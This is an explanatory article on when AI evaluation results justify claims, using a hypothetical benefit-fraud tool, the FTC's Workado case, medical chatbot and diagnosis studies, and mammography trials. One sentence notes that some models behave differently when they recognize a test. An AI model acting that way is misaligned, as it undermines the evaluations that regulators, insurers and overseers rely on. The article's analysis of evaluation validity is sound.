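# When an AI evaluation counts as evidence for regulators and insurers: conditions, populations and errors

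## What an AI evaluation measures and what it is taken to show

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system together with an interpretation of the result. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and researchers run them to compare methods. Agencies that buy a system, regulators that oversee it and insurers that may have to pay when it goes wrong also read the results, although they had no part in building it. Anyone who acts on a statement about a system in this way is a relying party.

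Most evaluations concern either capability or safety. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a capability evaluation as being about what a system can and cannot do, such as writing working code or sorting documents. A safety evaluation is about harm, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or whether it will help a stranger build a weapon. The two overlap. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures a capability, but the people who run it are mostly concerned about harm.

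The usual instrument for both is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can run on many models. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and make models easy to compare. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman make the more basic criticism that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

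### Measurement, evaluation and claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that people use one word for, with definitions from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing. A *measurement* assigns a value to a property of a system. In the paper's example, a system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, so its accuracy is 75%. An *evaluation* interprets the measurement in context, in this case that the system is proficient at competition-level algebra. A *claim* is the assertion, judgment or decision that somebody bases on the evaluation, for instance that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human does.

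Hardly anyone will dispute the count of 15 out of 20. The interpretation is easier to dispute; for example, the system's training data may have included these problems. The claim is even easier to dispute.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a test result. It is therefore a property of a claim and its evidence together, not of a test alone. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Whether a benchmark is good depends on the claim it is used to support. A set of Olympiad problems can be a sound basis for a narrower claim even if it is a poor test of reasoning in general.

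Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with two claims about a system that solves Olympiad problems accurately. The first is that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the second is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They consider the first claim reasonable because the skills are close. The second is a much larger inference, since human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which contest problems hardly test.

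(Even the textbook claim is a little shakier than they allow. The contest's organizers choose problems that school-level theory is enough to solve, and linear algebra is mostly a university subject. But checking is easy: give the system the textbook.)

The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a *criterion*, which is directly observable (such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook), from a *construct*, which is not (such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness). If the claim is about the criterion measured, such as accuracy on new Olympiad problems, the evaluator mainly has to show that the tested problems cover the field and that the result carries over to the new setting. If the claim is about a different criterion, the evaluator must also show that the measured score predicts that criterion. If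 it is about a construct, the evaluator has to show that the test captures the parts of that construct, agrees with other tests of it, and does not merely measure something else, such as memory.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same steps to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers have presented as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Experts wrote the questions, which helps support the modest claim that a system can answer questions of this type. The researchers found no evidence that the scores predict later performance on specialized assessments, and they found it unclear whether the benchmark separates scientific reasoning from stored knowledge. Concluding from a GPQA score that a system can make accurate medical diagnoses adds a further inference, from scientific reasoning to medical reasoning, which needs its own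 evidence.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six Olympiad problems. A year later, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100 percent. The higher score did not strengthen the case for expert ability. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several computer checkers. The proof does strengthen that case because it is direct evidence about research mathematics, which contest scores cannot provide.

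An evaluation run with an expert's help is evidence of what a model can do at its best. Keller and colleagues list separating best-case performance from average reliability as an open problem in AI measurement. A party relying on the evaluation for thousands of routine decisions usually needs to know the average reliability.

### Five forms of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues identify five forms of validity as most relevant to AI. *Content validity* is how well the test covers the cases that matter for the claim. *Criterion validity* is how well scores predict an outcome of interest or agree with a standard that people already have reason to trust. *Construct validity* is how closely the test measures the whole of the property its makers name and nothing else. *External validity* is how well a result holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. *Consequential validity*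 concerns the effects of interpreting and using the result, including whom it disadvantages and what incentives it creates for developers.

Of the kinds of validity, readers of test results are most likely to take construct validity on trust, because every benchmark has a name that suggests what it measures. To check whether those names fit the data, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks that did not give usable rankings. They then compared how benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models. For safety subjects such as bias and refusal, the rankings often agreed only weakly.

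BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, fared worse. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

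Their method has limits, which they acknowledge. It does not correct for general ability, which raises a model's scores on nearly everything, so scores on other benchmarks should somewhat resemble scores on reasoning tests. "Bias" may also refer to several different properties, in which case bias tests could agree only weakly even if all of them were well made. Either way, a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what a good score on it means.

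### A template for stating what was measured

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template that requires evaluators to specify what they are measuring: the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. In one of its examples, an evaluator of a tutoring system might measure the average (amount) performance (concept) on standardized questions (instances) from a Korean mathematics exam (population). In another, the evaluator measures the prevalence of stereotyping in the responses of a search engine with a chat interface during typical use. Each of the four terms needs a fuller definition than the word or two given in these examples.

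The evaluator needs to define the concept precisely, then set a procedure for applying it to single cases. "Stereotyping" means different things to different people, so if workers label responses before the evaluator has defined the term, their labels will reflect a mixture of their own definitions.

The evaluator has to decide what counts as one instance. A search response that looks harmless alone may look harmful next to the question that prompted it, so judging responses alone can give a different result from judging each response with its question.

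The population is everything the result should describe, and it is paired with a plan for sampling from it. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against using red-teaming to estimate how much stereotyping occurs in ordinary use, because red-teamers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior and the estimate would be far too high.

The amount is the quantity of interest, such as an average or a share, together with a method of estimating it from a sample and a statement of the uncertainty. The word "accuracy" can refer to two different quantities. The US standards institute NIST, in a summary of its statistical guidance (NIST's *New Report*, February 2026), separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark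 contains only some of those questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help with choosing what to measure or deciding what the result should change. Those choices depend on the use, so they are easier to think about with a concrete case.

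### A fraud tool that is "95% accurate"

In a hypothetical example, a company offers an AI tool to a national agency that pays housing benefit. The tool reads each application (a "case") and flags those that look fraudulent. When the tool flags a case, the agency holds back payment until a caseworker has looked into it. The company advertises the tool as "95% accurate".

In this invented example, the figure comes from a test the company ran on 1,000 closed cases from one region's files. Investigators had confirmed fraud in 500 of them and cleared the other 500. The tool's classification matched the investigators' in 950 cases. The arithmetic is sound, and the problem arises only when someone fills in the template.

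| Slot | The advertisement | The test behind it | What the agency wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | "95% accurate" | Share of cases sorted correctly, 950 of 1,000 | How often the tool flags honest applicants, and how often it misses fraud |
| Concept | Fraud, without a definition | Agreement with investigators' past verdicts | Actual fraud, as distinct from honest mistakes on a form |
| Instances | Not stated | Closed case files | New cases on the day they arrive |
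| Population | Not stated | One region's files, half of them fraudulent by design | Everyone who applies, nationwide, where most people are honest |

The advertisement gives a number but does not separate false positives (honest cases that the tool flags) from false negatives (fraud that it misses), though the two do very different harm. It also leaves out the range of uncertainty, the version of the tool, how suspicious a case must look before the tool flags it, and how long the result should hold. Readers cannot tell from it who ran the test, whether the tool works equally well for applicants who write poor English, or how well caseworkers managed without it.

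The test of the fraud tool treated investigators' verdicts as the truth, but investigators reach verdicts only on cases they look into. If they had spent years looking harder at one neighborhood than at others, a tool that learned to reproduce their suspicions would match their verdicts and appear very accurate. The accuracy figure would leave out any fraud that nobody had noticed.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the work of Salaudeen and colleagues, reduces the inquiry to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The company's test of the fraud tool closely matches one claim, that the tool agrees with investigators about 95% of the time on closed cases from this region, in an even mix of fraudulent and honest ones. The test is a weaker match for the claim that the tool will detect fraud reliably across the country. It is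 weaker still for the claim the agency probably cares about most, that buying the tool will save money without stopping rent payments for people who did nothing wrong. That result also depends on the caseworkers, and the test did not include any.

According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed that its detector could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic content. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, which is close to chance. Even if the detector was accurate on academic content, that would not have supported a claim about all types of text. The FTC's final order forbids Workado to make claims about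 the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.

### Why a ranking is not enough

A model's rank, the focus of much public discussion of evaluations, is rarely what a regulator or an insurer needs to know. The best of five fraud tools may still make too many errors to justify delaying anyone's rent payment, while the fourth best may be adequate if a caseworker reads every flagged file before payment stops. Rankings are also less reliable than they look. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions.

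*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) finds that basic questions about consequential systems often go unanswered, including whether a system works as intended, for whom, at what cost and with what side effects. A regulator permits a use, restricts it or sanctions someone for it, so it needs these answers to specify what it allows and recognize a breach. Workado's claim at least named a population, "all types of text", that a tester could check.

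To decide whether to insure the fraud tool and at what price, an insurer would want to estimate how many wrongly withheld payments a year will lead to legal claims against the agency or the company, and how much each claim will cost to settle. Neither first place on a leaderboard nor a score of "95% accurate" provides those estimates.

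## Conditions: where, how and for how long a result holds

The fraud tool's 950 correct classifications came from one version of the tool, run on one region's closed files with no caseworker involved. The agency would be buying whatever version the company supplies next year, to run on new applications from the whole country, with caseworkers deciding what to do about each flag. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows as four ways a test can differ from later use. Apart from populations, most of these differences fall under the *conditions of use*, which are the version, settings, tools, safeguards, users, workflow and period that a claim covers.

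### What an evaluator should write down

A regulator or insurer can use an evaluation only if the evaluator has stated these conditions. For the fraud tool, the list might look like this.

| Condition | What to state | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and the date of the test | An update may fix some errors and introduce others |
| Prompts and settings | The model's instructions, its randomness setting and the score at which it flags a case | A lower cutoff catches more fraud and flags more honest applicants |
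| Tools | The databases the model can search, such as payroll records | Without payroll records, the model cannot check an applicant's stated income |
| Safeguards | Any rules that block an output, such as flags that rest only on nationality | Removing the rule brings those flags back |
| Input types and languages | Online forms, scanned paper, letters, and the languages they are in | A scanning error can turn a rent of 900 into 9,000 |
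| Human review | Who reads a flagged file, for how long, and whether they can overrule the tool | A hurried caseworker may accept nearly every flag |
| Users | The training and experience of the caseworkers | New staff may read a suspicion score of 80 as an 80% chance of fraud |
| Workflow | What has happened before the tool runs, and what follows a flag | If the tool runs before the applicant's interview instead of after it, it has less to go on |
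| Period | The dates of the test cases and the date on which the claim lapses | Rents, rules and methods of fraud change |

The cutoff is easy to overlook. If an agency short of caseworkers raised it to get fewer flags, the 95% figure would no longer apply, even though the software had not changed.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator who runs each case once cannot tell how much of the score is luck. The wording of the prompt also affects the score, partly because it reflects elicitation (the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability). Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

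Nobody can test every combination of conditions, since nine conditions with three options each already give 19,683 combinations. The practical approach is to test the combination people will use, along with the few variations on it that seem most likely or most dangerous, and to limit the claim to what was tested, much as a driverless-car company limits the roads its cars may use.

### Workado: a new use for an old number

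Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, but it had changed nearly all the conditions under which that figure was obtained. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway developed the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and they put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on separate sets of academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results.

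Workado took its 98.3 percent figure from the academic results but promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose. It told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. It also listed Bard, Claude and GPT-4 among the programs whose writing the detector could recognize, although the students had used only ChatGPT. The FTC alleges that the company never tested the detector under any of these new conditions.

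The students had already published much lower figures for non-academic text. The 53 percent accuracy in the FTC's press release is, according to the complaint, the share of AI-written non-academic text that the model recognized (53.2 percent). The model's best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5 percent. The "independent testing" in the press release was done by the model's own developers, who were independent of Workado.

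If the two figures come from the same test with an even mix of human and AI text, which the FTC does not specify, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human writing, and roughly nine in ten of its mistakes were AI text that it missed. That would be a problem for a publisher trying to keep AI text out, but a student afraid of a false accusation might find it fairly reassuring.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), in the form proposed that April, requires the company to keep records of any test it relies on, including the test data and their sources, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and any tables of right and wrong answers. The company must also record why the test data suit the product's expected uses, which would have been hard to explain for the 98 percent claim.

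In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against another AI company, Rytr, and objected to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it. The Workado case is based instead on what a seller told its customers about accuracy.

### Distribution shift

The detector's drop in performance is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system handles in use. In the simplest kind, only the mix of cases changes. A system's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each type of case, weighted by how common that type is, so it can fall when the mix changes even if accuracy on each type stays the same.

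Suppose that 900 of the fraud tool's 1,000 test cases were online forms and 100 were scanned paper. The tool classified 873 of the online forms correctly (97%) and 77 of the scans (77%), for the advertised total of 950. In a district where half the applicants use paper, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 77%, or 87%. An evaluator who knows the district's mix can calculate this before anyone installs the tool.

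That calculation assumes that accuracy on each type of case stays the same, but it may change. If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit, files that used to indicate fraud become lawful claims, and a tool that learned the old pattern will be wrong about them. Applicants who commit fraud may also learn which discrepancies lead to a flag and avoid them. No calculation can supply a result for a type of case missing from the test, such as letters in a language that nobody in the first region used.

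Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, which does little to reveal a shift. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the same artefact can end up in both parts, so a model can score well without the ability that score implies. If investigators in the test region attached a particular form to files they already suspected, the fraud tool could learn to look for the form. It would then score well on the held-back files and badly in a region with different paperwork. Files from another region or a later year make a harder and more useful test.

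### When a number is justified

A rate such as "95% of cases" is meaningful only if the set of cases is defined. The benefit agency can define one by listing every application it received last year. It can then draw a random sample and have investigators decide each case. The tool does one job, the input has a known form, and each case has a right answer, though establishing it is sometimes expensive. In a bounded workflow like this, the evaluator can use a percentage with a margin of error to draw conclusions about the untested cases.

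Mukundan and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, detecting diabetic eye disease that needs referral from photographs of the retina. The condition has a clinical definition and visible signs, and eye doctors can supply the reference answers, so error rates have a clear meaning. Even so, Mukundan and colleagues say the evidence supports only detecting the disease in photographs, and that using the system to guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic needs further validation.

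An open-ended chatbot has no such list, because people can ask about anything, in any language, over one message or fifty. Before launch, there are no conversations to sample from. It is also unclear whether the unit should be a message, a conversation or a person. Each reply influences what the user writes next, so two versions of a chatbot will have different conversations, and those recorded with an old version are an imperfect test of a new one.

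After launch, the provider can sample its logs. A random sample from March could support a claim about how often the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in March, to the people who were then using it. That is a real number, though it comes late and covers one product. (Anyone who gave up on the chatbot in February is not in it.)

Without such a sample, an evaluator can still make claims about individual scenarios, such as "When an adult describes a sudden, very severe headache in a single English message, this version recommends emergency care in 57 of 60 runs." A set of these claims can be very informative, especially if it covers the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. But an average across them depends on which scenarios the evaluator chose to write, so it doesn't estimate how often the system makes mistakes in ordinary use.

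### The same model, with and without a person

Of all the conditions in an evaluation, developers are most tempted to leave out users, since recruiting them is slow and expensive. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the effect of including them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms.

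The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

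Performance fell at two points in the conversations. First, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users often failed to use the suggestions they received. The replies suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%. Two users sent the model very similar descriptions of a brain bleed, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

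Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and how often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

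The study's models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so its percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot on sale today. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will. Another limit is that the participants were acting out a written scenario, without the pain or fear of a real patient. The gap between how well the AI does alone and how well people do with it is harder to dismiss, partly because experts show it too. The researchers cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

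### What a simulated diagnosis can support

In an October 2026 study in *Science*, Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system more realistically than an exam does. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask and which tests to order, and updates its diagnosis as results arrive. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticized multiple-choice tests by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

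An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case information and reveals each part only when the doctor or AI system asks for it.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

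The comparison also depended on the conditions under which the physicians worked. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO was a little over twice as accurate as physicians with references and almost four times as accurate as physicians without. The physicians also worked alone, and the comparison included no specialist teams, which would normally handle such cases in a hospital. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the Microsoft study, notes that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the underlying models. The 83% therefore applies to a particular combination of model and coordinating software, and a hospital that bought the same software with a cheaper model would need a new figure.

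Microsoft's study supports the claim that, when the facts of a case are available on request, the system finds the correct diagnosis more often than a generalist working alone. The study by Bean and colleagues supports the claim that three 2024 chatbots did not help members of the public judge ten common situations better than their usual methods did. The two claims are compatible, and neither is about patients' health.

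The older study's results may not carry over to the newer one, because the two differ in who leads the conversation. Bean's participants decided what to tell the chatbot. MAI-DxO asks the questions, as a doctor would, which might prevent many of the incomplete accounts that caused problems in Bean's study. But the Gatekeeper answers from a written case, while a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Simulated patients were a poor match for real ones in Bean's study, which is a good reason to test MAI-DxO with real patients. Microsoft plans to do so with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

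### How evidence expires

A result can match its claim on the day of the test and stop matching it later. To account for this, the FTC's proposed order would require Workado to have adequate, timely evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, call the underlying property *temporal validity* and treat renewing evidence as part of running an AI system.

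Model updates are the most obvious cause. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can replace it overnight under the same product name, and a deployer may learn of it only when the outputs change. The overall score is a poor measure of what changed. A new version of the fraud tool might also classify 950 of the 1,000 test cases correctly, having fixed 30 old errors and made 30 new ones. If the new errors all concern applicants with two jobs, the agency has a serious problem even though the score is still 95%.

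Drift is gradual distribution shift, in which the system stays the same but the cases it handles become less like those in the test. A rent that looked suspicious in the test files may be ordinary three years later.

Users change as well. Caseworkers who checked every flag carefully in the first month may come to trust the tool and stop checking, or may see so many false alarms that they ignore it. Using the tool can also bias later tests of it. If investigators look mainly at flagged cases, most of the fraud they confirm will be fraud the tool flagged, and a later test on their files will make the tool look better than it is.

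How long a result holds depends on the system. A result for the eye-disease system may hold longer than one for a fraud-detection system, because human retinas change more slowly than methods of fraud. It may stop holding, however, if the clinic buys a different camera.

### What should trigger a new test

Revalidation means repeating all or part of an evaluation because the system or its conditions of use have changed. For the fraud tool, the agency and the company might agree on the following.

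| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model, prompt, tools or safeguards | Run both versions on the same cases, read every case on which they differ, then test the new version on recent cases |
| The agency moves the cutoff | Recount both kinds of error at the new cutoff, using the scores already on file |
| The agency adds a region, language or type of form | Test on cases of the new kind before launch |
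| The benefit rules change | Have investigators decide a sample of cases again under the new rules, then retest the tool |
| The agency cuts staff or changes how they review flags | Test the tool and the caseworkers together |
| A serious error occurs, or many appeals succeed | Find the cause, and stop relying on the claim for similar cases in the meantime |
| The claim reaches its end date | Test on a fresh sample, even if nothing seems to have changed |

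Only the company can see several of these events, so the agency needs a contract that requires the company to announce updates in advance. The parties should also settle the triggers before the tool goes live, because once it is saving money, everyone involved has a reason to call a change minor. Srivastava and Sah similarly want organizations to specify beforehand how much confidence a decision requires.

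A failed retest should have consequences, and Mukundan and colleagues list four: narrowing the permitted use, requiring more evidence, withdrawing the claim, and reconsidering the decisions that relied on it. For the agency, reconsidering decisions would mean revisiting the cases of applicants whose payments it had withheld.

### What monitoring can replace

Monitoring is the continuous observation of a system in use. The agency can track the share of applications that the tool flags, how often caseworkers overrule it, and how many applicants complain. These figures are good for detecting a change but less useful for explaining it. If the share of flagged applications rises by half in a month, fraud may have increased, or the tool may have started flagging honest people.

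Ordinary monitoring also misses most false negatives, because nobody investigates an application that looked fine. To correct this, the agency can send investigators a random sample of all applications, flagged and unflagged, without telling them what the tool decided. This costs money, but it gives the agency current error rates and can replace scheduled retests as long as the conditions stay the same.

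Monitoring cannot replace testing before an update. It detects a bad update only after the update has affected real applicants, and a rare but severe error may not appear in the data for months.

Monitoring also cannot show what would have happened without the system unless someone arranged a comparison. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced it through a randomized rollout, records every case in which a clinician overrules it, and checks for drift. The second let clinicians use it when they found it helpful and kept only the accuracy figure. If a regulator later asks whether the model improved care, the first hospital can compare patients treated with and without it, but the second has no comparison group and cannot create one afterwards.

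## Errors: which mistakes occur and what they lead to

The fraud tool can wrongly flag an honest family, which then goes without its rent money, or miss a fraudster, who then gets paid. The agency needs to know how many of each mistake to expect.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

The tool's errors are false positives (honest applications it flags) and false negatives (fraudulent applications it misses). Its correct results are *true positives* (fraudulent applications it flags) and *true negatives* (honest applications it leaves alone).

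Suppose the agency receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 2% are fraudulent. When it tested the tool on a random sample from the whole country, the tool flagged 90% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones. If those rates hold, a year's results will look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
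| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 90%
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) = 93,100 ÷ 98,000 = 95%
- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 1,800 ÷ 6,700 = 26.9%
- Negative predictive value = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false negatives) = 93,100 ÷ 93,300 = 99.8%

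Sensitivity and specificity describe how the tool classifies cases whose true status is known. A caseworker with a flagged file doesn't know the applicant's true status, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. That share is about 27%, so nearly three out of four flagged applicants are honest.

The tool's accuracy is (1,800 + 93,100) ÷ 100,000, or 94.9%. A tool that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 98%, because it would be right about all 98,000 honest applications. The company could still fairly say that the national sample had confirmed its advertisement.

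If the 50 errors in the company's original test were 25 missed frauds and 25 false flags, the tool's sensitivity in that test was 95%. Nationwide it is 90%, so the tool misses twice the share of frauds that it did in the test. The accuracy figure barely reflects this decline because fraud is such a small part of the total.

### The base rate

In the company's test, half the files were fraudulent, so under the same even split of errors the tool raised 475 correct flags and 25 false ones. Nationwide there are 49 honest applications for every fraudulent one. Even a small error rate among so many honest people produces more flags than a high detection rate among so few fraudsters. The general formula is:

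Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The tool flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest applications, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. The odds are 1 to 49 before the flag and 18 to 49 after it, which is a probability of 18 in 67, or about 27%.

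With sensitivity and specificity held at 90% and 95%, the results at other base rates are as follows.

| Share of applications that are fraudulent | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 94.9% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

Accuracy creeps upward as the flags become nearly worthless. Anyone who receives a predictive value from a test therefore has to ask how common the thing was among the test cases. (In practice sensitivity and specificity may change as well, because a place with more fraud may also have different fraud, and both can differ between groups of applicants.)

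### Moving the cutoff

Suppose the results above come from a cutoff of 70 on the tool's suspicion score. Two other cutoffs might give the following results on the same 100,000 applications.

| Cutoff | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,940 | 60 | 14,700 | 12% | 85.2% |
| 70 | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 27% | 94.9% |
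| 90 | 1,200 | 800 | 490 | 71% | 98.7% |

Lowering the cutoff from 70 to 50 catches 140 more frauds and flags 9,800 more honest people, or 70 for each extra fraud. Raising it from 70 to 90 flags 4,410 fewer honest people but misses 600 more frauds. Accuracy is highest at 90, where the tool misses 40% of all fraud, so a company that tunes its product for accuracy on realistic data may end up with a tool that flags very little. The right setting depends on how bad the agency thinks each error is, a judgment no test can measure.

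A seller can choose a cutoff that makes whichever rate it quotes look good, so a fair comparison holds one error rate fixed and compares the other. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a commercial AI system on more than 250,000 Danish mammograms at two cutoffs, one where its sensitivity matched the average for the radiologists who read the images first, and one where its specificity did.

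### A trial that reports both kinds of error

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for a system in real use. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read each one. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support improved detection without recalling a larger share of healthy women.

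Nobody knows on the day of screening which cancers the radiologists have missed. To count these false negatives, the researchers waited two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, but it does not show whether AI support reduces missed cancers.

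Sensitivity clearly rose with AI, but the number of cancers that surfaced in the two years after screening fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and about 262 without, a difference of 76. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers found would presumably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused any trouble. Sensitivity rises in either case, because each extra cancer found counts as a success. For someone mainly worried about missed cancers, the counts of 82 and 93 are more relevant than sensitivity.

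*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review that includes interim results from the Swedish trial, reports that 28.3% of women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 24.8% of those recalled without it. These figures are close to the fraud tool's 27%, even though the screening has much better specificity, because breast cancer is rarer among screened women than fraud is among the applicants. A predictive value that is acceptable for recalling women can still be much too low for stopping payments, because a recalled woman faces more tests and an anxious wait, while a flagged applicant's rent goes unpaid.

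### Filters that block too much or too little

Many chatbots have a safety filter, a separate model that checks users' requests or the chatbot's replies and blocks harmful ones. The filter makes a false negative error when it lets a harmful message through and a false positive error when it blocks a legitimate one. If an evaluation reports only false negatives, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score.

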